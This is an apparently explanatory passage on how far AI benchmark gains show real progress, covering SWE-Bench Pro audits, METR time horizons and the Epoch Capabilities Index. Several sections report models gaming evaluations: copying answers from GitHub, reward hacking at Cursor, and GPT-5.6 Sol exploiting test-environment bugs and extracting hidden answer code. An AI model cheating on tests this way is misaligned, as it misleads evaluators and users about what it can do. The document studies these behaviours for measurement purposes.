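| The model inferred the missing requirement from nearby code | The same renaming | The passes continue |
| The auditors were wrong about the task | Engineers solve it from the instructions alone | Most of them pass |

These explanations affect the transfer claim very differently. A model with general methods should be able to infer an unstated requirement from a project's style, whereas a remembered repair fits the resemblance claim. Looking up an answer is evidence of what the model does with internet access, but little evidence of whether it could have solved the task itself.

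Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. When they blocked GitHub, the model still passed 237 of those tasks, so it had copied many answers that it could have produced without GitHub. The other 114 passes were worth almost 16 points on the full benchmark. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain found a similar pattern at Cursor, a company that sells a programming tool and its own coding model. Blocking access to the answers sharply lowered the score of a newer Anthropic model but barely affected an older one.

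### What remains of the rise

The measured score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 57 points. Applying the bounds to both scores gives the smallest rise on sound items consistent with the data, which occurs if the earlier model failed every faulty item and the later model passed them all.

| Share of items that are faulty | Earlier score on sound items | Later score on sound items | Smallest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
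| 27.4% (OpenAI's agents) | 0–32% | 73–100% | 41 points |
| 30% | 0–33% | 72–100% | 39 points |
| 34.1% (OpenAI's engineers) | 0–35% | 70–100% | 35 points |
| 65.7% (every task Dan and colleagues changed or removed) | 0–68% | 43–100% | None guaranteed |

By OpenAI's counts, faulty items cannot account for the whole rise, and the rise on sound items could have been larger than 57 points. The last row defines faults far too broadly, but it shows how quickly the bounds become useless as the share of faulty items grows.

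Copying weakens this conclusion because a model can look up the answers to sound items too. Suppose copying added 16 points to the later score and nothing to the earlier one. Without those points, and with 30% of the items faulty, the later score on sound items would lie between about 49% and 92%, and the smallest possible rise would be 16 points.

Copying and leaks also make the rise weaker evidence for the transfer claim. If they raise the probability of such a rise under the resemblance claim from 0.2 to 0.4, and its probability under the transfer claim stays at 0.6, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. (These values are also illustrative.)

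The scores on the repaired benchmark are better evidence. Dan and colleagues tested 11 models on the 642 remaining tasks without internet access and regraded every patch on a clean copy of the project. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9%, and the weakest model 87.2%. Faulty tests and looked-up answers are therefore poor explanations for the high scores of late 2026, although the models may have memorized some fixes during training.

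Part of this review started from failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so it was more likely to remove tasks those models had failed than tasks they had wrongly passed. This search newly flagged only 39 tasks, about 5% of the original benchmark. It could affect the ranking of the top models but not the overall results.

None of the 11 models dates from 2025, so these results can't show the true rise. Outside groups could measure it directly by taking the model that scored 23.3% and running it on the same 642 tasks under the same rules. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, has already built its own setup for the original tasks. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that it checked the setup by reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4.

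### Patches that maintainers would accept

A patch can pass sound tests and still be one that a project would reject. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

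The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years before, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so that a model whose patches the maintainers approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests (standard error 2.7 points).

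Some rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first kind counts much against the transfer claim, since a solver can find a correct method and present it untidily. METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on the models, because the models had one attempt, while human programmers normally get feedback and revise their patches. In an earlier study, METR (2025) estimated that patches that passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes more work, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole job.

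In METR's comparison, maintainers' approval of patches seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. So the tests overstated how many patches were acceptable, but it remains unclear whether they overstated the rate of improvement.

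METR's data are also somewhat hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. For 27 issues, maintainers reviewed patches that the tests had rejected, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. If strict tests caused most failures, they should have found many more. However, METR did not choose these patches at random, and a maintainer may reject a working patch for its style. The two results are easier to reconcile if strict tests matter mostly for the tasks that strong models keep failing.

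### The auditor's interest and the audit trail

OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks. As The Decoder noted about the first audit, calling a benchmark contaminated casts doubt on rivals that do well on it. OpenAI also stood to benefit if people stopped using SWE-Bench Pro. In June, a month before OpenAI's second audit, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced it in a ranking of coding tools because some models had copied solutions. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then climbed from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

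This interest could affect which benchmarks OpenAI audits and whether it looks harder for faults that cause failures or faults that allow passes, but anyone can check the faults it has described. The review by Dan and colleagues also supports OpenAI's main finding, even though Scale AI had an interest in defending its own benchmark. OpenAI also had to withdraw its own advice after five months, which would be embarrassing to announce without good reason.

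But outsiders cannot check OpenAI's count task by task. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that the company did not say which SWE-Bench Pro tasks it had judged faulty. Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail", under which anyone who publishes a score should also publish how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what was done to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher should report a second score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks, such as one on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without describing what the benchmark contains.

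With a label for each task and a record of which tasks a model passed, a reader could replace the range of 72% to 100% with a single figure. Each side could also test the other's usual explanation by counting the failures on strict tests and the passes on lenient ones.

Such a trail takes time to produce. The 23 engineers who reviewed flagged tasks for Dan and colleagues spent 404 hours doing so. Future models could also learn the hidden requirements if they are published, so it is safest to publish the most detailed labels only for benchmarks that developers are about to retire, or to leave them with an independent auditor. A summary of the faults by type and direction would reveal much less and still show readers whether to expect a higher or lower corrected score.

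## METR's time horizons and several numbers from the same runs

METR, the organisation that asked maintainers to review AI-written patches, is best known for a chart of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Benchmark percentages are hard to relate to real work, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring a model's time horizon instead. This is the length of task that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people.

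*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how the horizon on METR's chart rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. These horizons are estimates based on METR's test runs, and different analyses of the same runs can give very different horizons.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first pays people to do the tasks and records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR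 records each attempt as a success or a failure.

Next, METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the model's chance of success as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from ten to twenty. The fit chooses the values of h and β that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

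t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With such a shallow curve, the model should succeed on 60% of six-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

A model's success rate on an individual task can be far from 50% even when the task's length matches the model's 50% horizon. METR originally estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

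### Doubling times from 89 to 196 days

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows how long the best models' horizon took to double on each suite. The last column extends each trend on the new suite by a year, starting from the new estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Yearly growth, new suite | 320 minutes after a year |
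|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

A model with a 19-hour horizon could do about half of the tasks that take a person two or three working days, while one with a 93-hour horizon could do about half of those that take over two working weeks. People who cite "METR's doubling time" without saying which period it covers can therefore differ by a factor of nearly five in the horizon they forecast for the following year.

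The rows do not contradict each other, because the long-run figure averages a slower early period with a faster recent one. The recent trend is steeper on the new suite because the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The long-run figure hardly moved, partly because METR reused the old estimates for models from before 2023.

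### A correction in March and the choices that remain

METR had also mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes in its fitting procedure, which made every curve too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons were too high. Removing the penalty in March 2026 cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR (2026).

On an exponential trend, a gap between two estimates corresponds to a length of time. Cutting an estimate by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, or one month of growth at the fastest rate in the table. A correction of that size matters for comparing two models released within a few months of each other, but much less for judging whether horizons are growing quickly.

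Other choices have no single right answer. In one check, METR counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope shallow. Without them, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

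The recorded task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of its guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest recorded lengths are more likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it closer to the top of the range. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no noise.

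Finally, about 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. The table combines the last two choices for that model.

| Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Task lengths as recorded | 12.0 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Task lengths adjusted for noise | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |

METR's preferred explanation for the drop on private tasks is that a few tasks can change a time horizon substantially. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of tasks about optimising machine-learning systems, a kind of work at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good elsewhere too. Contamination is another possible explanation, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

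All four values lie inside METR's 95% confidence interval for the model, which runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. The interval therefore reflects which tasks happened to be in the suite, which METR considers a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

### Three ways to score cheating

The numbers differed most for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

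METR normally scores these attempts as failures, which gives Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement.

The lowest and highest values differ by more than four and a half doublings, which is between 13 months and two and a half years of growth, depending on the trend used. The analyses treat the same attempts as evidence of different things, so better statistics would not remove this gap.

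### Averaging over the analyses

The right analysis depends on what the number will be used for. A cheating attempt counts as a failure if an employer wants to know what Sol will complete within the rules, but as a success if a security team wants to know which automatic checks Sol can get past. Evaluating the transfer claim requires knowing how Sol would have done on those tasks if it had not cheated, which is harder to determine.

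Scoring the cheating attempts as failures assumes that Sol would have failed all of those tasks without cheating, and scoring them as successes assumes that it would have solved them all. Discarding them assumes that whether Sol cheated on a task is unrelated to whether it could have solved it, which is doubtful because a model may cheat mainly when it is stuck.

A person who is unsure which analysis is right can assign a credence to each, estimate the probability of a specific claim under each, and average those probabilities, weighted by the credences. The table shows this calculation for the claim that Sol's honest 50% horizon is above 24 hours. The credences are illustrative, and the probabilities are rough readings of METR's intervals.

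| Treatment of cheating | Credence in the treatment | Probability of more than 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Discarded | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Successes | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.44** |

A report of the average should include the range, as in "44%, but between 12% and 100% depending on how one treats cheating". Someone else who gives the three treatments credences of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 gets an average of 68%. The two people can then see that they disagree about what the cheating means, and can look at the transcripts of the attempts that involved it.

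Averaging the horizons is less reliable. With the credences in the table, and 270 hours for the highest estimate, the ordinary weighted mean is 45 hours and the geometric mean is 25. The ordinary mean is so high because the 270-hour estimate, with a credence of only 0.05, contributes 13.5 of the 45 hours. Calculating the probability of a definite claim avoids this problem, because each analysis can add no more than its own credence to that probability.

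Only defensible analyses belong in the average. METR's uncorrected values from before March should get no weight, because everyone agrees that the slope penalty was a mistake. Evidence can also change the weights. METR compared several curves by hiding each family of similar tasks in turn and predicting the results from the rest. A curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 8 hours instead of 12. METR also concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, which is a reason to distrust its 270-hour estimate.

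### What "at least 16 hours" means

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current task suite. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives that model's horizon as "at least 16 hours" and reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take that long. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails.

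A kitchen scale that stops at five kilograms has the same limitation. If the needle is at the end, the bag may weigh six kilograms or twenty. Statisticians call this a censored observation, and we can use it by asking how probable each account made it that the true value would be above the limit.

Suppose one account of AI progress predicted a horizon of around 10 hours for a model of this date and a rival predicted around 20, each uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. (These figures are illustrative and assume a normal curve on the logarithm of the horizon.) A horizon of 16 hours or more then has a probability of 0.25 under the slower account and 0.62 under the faster one, so the likelihood ratio is 2.5 in favour of the faster. Treating the bound as a measurement of exactly 16 hours would give a ratio of only 1.2, because 16 lies between the two predictions. Assuming a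 true value of 40 hours would give 4.3, but METR's finding doesn't establish a value that high.

A bound is weak evidence for one account over another if both predicted values well above it. With predictions of 40 and 80 hours and the same uncertainty, the probabilities of exceeding the bound are 0.90 and 0.99, and their ratio is 1.1. METR's old suite therefore could not be used to determine whether growth sped up after Mythos Preview. The bound is also an estimate and may be wrong, so all these ratios should be somewhat closer to 1.

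The same reasoning applies to the people whose attempts were used to time the tasks. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes more than six hours. METR left such attempts out because people often gave up for unrelated reasons. In January, one of the original study's main authors acknowledged in a post for METR (2026) that including them as lower bounds would have increased the measured task lengths.

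### Few long tasks and a low bar

Critics complained about the small number of long tasks well before models reached the ceiling. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the one- to four-hour range. If a model passes half of 14 independent tasks, the standard error of its success rate is 13 percentage points. The post also notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of one- to two-hour tasks but on none of the two- to four-hour tasks. METR's smooth curve fitted this sudden drop badly and gave a horizon of 59 minutes.

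METR accepts much of this. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but people have completed only 5 of them under timed conditions, and the other lengths are estimates. METR argues that its main result is the trend. If every task length were double its true value, correcting the error would halve all the horizons but leave the doubling time unchanged. An error that affected only the long tasks would be more serious because it would distort the recent part of the trend, a risk METR acknowledges in its January post.

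Another objection is that a 50% success rate is too low to be useful. METR agrees that some work needs success rates of 98% or more, and says that a 50% horizon does not tell people which tasks they can delegate. It uses 50% because higher rates are much harder to measure. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

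METR also publishes 80% horizons, which show a similar trend. But they come from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizons, so they support the trend less than a separate measurement would. A model's 80% horizon can even fall when the model improves on very hard tasks, because more successes there make the curve shallower.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as contrived and the human testers as a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR responds to the first criticism by limiting its claims. Its tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that software can check, whereas most jobs depend on other people and on knowledge of earlier work. The human times are closer to what a new employee or freelancer would take than to what someone who knows the project would take. METR also says that top engineers would be faster than its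 testers, so a different group would have produced different horizons.

Companies' records of their own work can be used to check these horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to these two figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He gives about nine minutes for Google.

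Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart exceed these 80% horizons by factors of 33 and 41. Part of the gap comes from whose time is counted. He reports that an expert in a particular field might finish METR's tasks up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If the companies' estimates assume such experts, a factor of three or four remains, which messier work could explain. The comparison also relies on a horizon inferred from another index, because METR's suite could no longer measure the best models. Naam's evidence is strong against reading the chart as a forecast of office work, but much weaker against the claim that models have improved on the kind of task METR tests.

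### What longer horizons say about reasoning

The steps of a long task, in METR's sense, depend on one another, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. To succeed, a model must use its own intermediate results and avoid or repair the errors that build up over many steps. Most of the tasks are also private, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole rise in time horizons.

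But we can't tell from a horizon which method a model used. The tasks are graded automatically, and developers train models on huge numbers of automatically graded problems. Such training could raise the horizon by making more of the tasks familiar. If the probability of the rise is 0.8 under the transfer claim and 0.6 under the resemblance claim (again, illustrative numbers), the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3.

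Results from other fields provide a little more evidence. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. This gap is poor evidence for the resemblance claim because it is partly due to the models' poor visual perception, which is not a measure of reasoning. However, the fields with fast growth are also ones where software can easily check the answers.

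Tasks that need judgement provide a better test. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including rating conceptual arguments. On 20 November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says the new chart includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

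The models did worse on the tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The resemblance claim predicts this weakness, because developers find it hard to train models on work that software cannot grade. The transfer claim is also consistent with it, since a model could have general methods for solving well-defined problems and still be bad at deciding which problems are worth solving. If the probability of this weakness is assumed to be 0.7 under the resemblance claim and 0.5 under the transfer claim, the likelihood ratio for transfer is about 0.7, which roughly cancels the 1.3 from the rise in horizons.

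## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the counting of related benchmarks

METR's horizons come from one suite of tasks, mostly in software. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, puzzles and other fields into one number for each AI model. Epoch AI developed the method because most benchmarks saturate too soon to show a long-term trend. People who use the index, or who read a table of high scores, have to decide how much more to change their beliefs after five good results than after one.

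### How the index compares models that took different tests

Examiners use a method called item response theory to compare pupils who sat different exams, and the index adapts it. The S-shaped curve described earlier links each AI model's capability C to its score through the benchmark's difficulty D and slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score as:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

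A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope controls how quickly scores change with capability around that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

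Benchmarks with steeper slopes give stronger evidence about models whose capability is near the benchmark's difficulty. A model with a capability of 140 should solve 25% of the ARC-AGI puzzles, and a model at 150 should solve 72%. One solved puzzle therefore favours a capability of 150 over 140 by a likelihood ratio of 2.9. With WeirdML's slope, the ratio would be 1.5.

The formula also works in reverse. If a model scores s on a benchmark, its capability differs from the benchmark's difficulty by:

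C − D = ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

In this invented example, three models took two benchmarks with known slopes.

| Model | Easy benchmark (slope 0.1) | Hard benchmark (slope 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | Not tested |
| B | 73% | 12% |
| C | Not tested | 50% |

Model B's scores put it about 10 points above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 10 points below that of the hard one, so the two difficulties are 20 points apart. Model A is about 5 points above the easy benchmark and Model C is level with the hard one. C is therefore 15 points more capable than A, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

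In practice, nobody knows the slopes beforehand, and a single shared model isn't enough to estimate them. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Its original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current version of the index is Bayesian and gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability.

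### Progress from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4o set a record of 128.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in May 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

The order of the top models is less certain. Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, about three weeks of progress, but their 90% intervals largely overlap, running from 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Scores also change when Epoch adds data and refits the formula. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 148.75 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 147.51 in a later table, a drop equal to about a month of progress.

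In its original study, Epoch AI also looked for a change of pace. The best fit put it in April 2024, after which the leading models improved 1.95 times as fast, just short of the study's threshold of 2 for an acceleration. In simulations without any acceleration, the method detected one 38% of the time on average. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, a detection would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6.

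The index would also overstate progress if developers improved their models only on the tests they advertise. To check this, Epoch estimated capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that major developers had reported and once from benchmarks that none of them had. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were higher by about two and a half months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced a difference that large about 22% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that developers had tuned their models to the tests.

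### Conclusions that depend on the scale

Because the formula uses only the difference between C and D, the data cannot fix a zero or a unit. Epoch chose them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes GPT-5's score 15% higher. On the original study's scale, the same models scored 1.81 and 2.65, a difference of 46%. Neither percentage is meaningful, because both depend on where zero is set. But the best score rose 2.3 times as fast after September 2024 as it did for models without reasoning, and that ratio would be the same with any zero and unit.

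The relative size of two improvements could change if a different curve were used to relate capability to benchmark scores. On the S-shaped curve, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes twice as much added capability as going from 50% to 60%. If scores rose in a straight line until they reached 100%, the two steps would take the same amount. Epoch tried such a line, and it fitted the data about as well. The benchmark scores therefore don't establish which of two improvements was larger, even when they clearly show which model is better.

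Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other quantities need not rise in proportion to the index. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would multiply the horizon by about seven annually, and each 5-point gain would add about as many hours as all earlier progress combined. A steady rise on the index and exponential growth on METR's chart can therefore reflect the same progress.

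Critics object that general ability has no natural scale, so there is no fact about which of these pictures is right. Music examiners can rank pianists by grade, but nobody can say whether the step from grade 2 to grade 3 is as large as the step from grade 7 to grade 8. The critics are right that the index's intervals are equal because of its formula, not because of an independent measurement. This matters little for predicting which model will score higher on a new test, but it matters a lot for judging whether AI progress is speeding up, so anyone making that judgment should say which scale they are using.

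The mix of tests has changed too. Since 2024, researchers have released many benchmarks of mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, where reasoning models do best. Suppose a measured acceleration has a probability of 0.8 if general ability improved faster, and 0.5 if only the tests changed in this way. (These probabilities are assumptions, as are the other likelihoods, credences and correlations used below to illustrate calculations.) The likelihood ratio is then 1.6. METR's chart also shows faster growth since 2024, but METR's longer tasks resemble the newer benchmarks more than the older ones, so the two findings may share a cause.

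### Why five good scores are not five pieces of evidence

Suppose a model does well on five benchmarks, and each result alone has a likelihood ratio of 3 for the transfer claim. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be 3⁵, or 243. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in the transfer claim would then raise it to 0.99.

But the results are probably related even if the resemblance claim is true. Training a model on a huge range of exercises makes many tests familiar at once, so after it does well on one test, success on the next is less surprising.

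To calculate how much this matters, treat each result as a number with variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two results if a given claim is true. The variance of the sum of n results has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent results would have variance σ²/m. The two are equal when:

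m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

So n correlated results provide as much evidence as m independent ones. With five results and a correlation of 0.8, m is 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. If the results are normally distributed with the same spread under both claims, the combined likelihood ratio is 3 to the power of m, or about 3.7. The credence rises from 0.25 to 0.55, only slightly above the 0.50 that a single result would give.

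| Correlation given each claim | Independent results that five are worth | Combined ratio of five | Highest possible ratio for any number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 243 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 21 | 243 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The last column follows because m approaches 1/r as the number of results grows. At a correlation of 0.8, adding a hundred more benchmarks of the same kind could not raise the ratio above 3.9.

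Besides the normal curve, the formula assumes that all results are equally informative, that every pair has the same correlation, and that this correlation is the same under both claims. It also leaves out the possibility that the tests share a fault. If all five tests might have leaked, a fifth pass could lower the credence that the first four raised, as in Bovens and Hartmann's example of an unreliable instrument.

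r is the correlation that remains between scores on two benchmarks once we assume that a particular claim is true. It depends on the claim, so it should not be taken from the correlation across many models on a leaderboard. If the question is whether a model's capability is 140 or 150, each answer fixes the capability. Epoch's formula treats scores as independent once capability is fixed, so five scores count as five pieces of evidence, however closely they correlate on a leaderboard.

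The transfer claim does not determine how capable a model is. A highly capable model might have general methods, or it might have seen many similar problems. Either way, its capability raises or lowers all its scores together. If differences in capability account for four-fifths of the variance in scores under each claim, and the rest is specific to each test, r is 0.8, but nobody has measured the true figure.

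A varied set of tests helps more than a long one. Suppose three of the five benchmarks are mathematics contests and two are games, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group and none between them. Together, the contests count as 1.15 independent results and the games as 1.11, so the combined ratio is 3 to the power of 2.26, or about 12.

Related tests also distort the index. Epoch acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight, even though the questions and answers would stay the same. The split would also make a model's capability look more precisely known than it is, because the formula treats the two halves as independent.

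### Four abilities instead of one

One number per model also hides differences in what models are good at. In Epoch's original study, several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. An earlier analysis by Epoch had found that the second most important pattern in benchmark scores, after general capability, was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which Epoch named "Claudiness".

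The differences between people and AI models are even larger. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy but score barely above chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups.

In August 2026, researchers extended the index to four abilities and added human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark has four weights, one for each ability, and a test-taker's expected score depends on the weighted sum of their abilities. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

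| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, visual physics puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science questions, FrontierMath | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro and other long tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests, mostly saturated | Unclear, because the leading models had not taken them |

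The four-ability version predicted scores that the researchers had held back much better than a one-ability version did, so the extra abilities capture real patterns in the scores. But only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. The average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Very different sets of abilities explained the data equally well, and the calculation gave different answers when the researchers repeated it.

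They therefore added two assumptions. First, they required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and committees to be at least as good as their members. Second, they assumed that each new release in a family of models would probably improve on the last, and by more if more time had passed, although strong data could override this. With only the first assumption, the runs still disagreed about what the four abilities were, but they agreed once the second was added.

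Even then, four of the ten runs ranked the human groups differently and placed the leading models lower than average people in fluid intelligence. The number of runs that reach a given answer depends partly on where they start, so this split does not mean there is a 60% probability that the models are above average people.

If a new model has few scores, its estimated improvement may come mostly from the assumption that new releases improve. Citing that estimate as evidence of steady progress would treat the assumption as data.

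### When a score can be called "reasoning"

The four abilities are factors, hidden quantities that statisticians use to explain why some scores rise and fall together. In the simplest factor model, each test score is a multiple of the factor plus noise. If two tests each correlate at 0.9 with the factor and their noise is independent, they correlate at 0.81 with each other. Researchers can use this calculation to find that tests share a factor, but they still have to work out what the factor is.

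*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that larger models do better at so many tasks that the main factor in ordinary factor models often stands for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a network). Attempts to extract capabilities using scaling laws, which predict performance from size, don't account for measurement error, so the extracted capabilities are hard to interpret and fit the original benchmarks too closely.

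The thesis combines the two methods in a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with some error. When this model was fitted to results from a public leaderboard, it no longer had a dominant factor that looked like size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling-law method did. The method is harder to apply to leading models because developers often keep those models' sizes secret.

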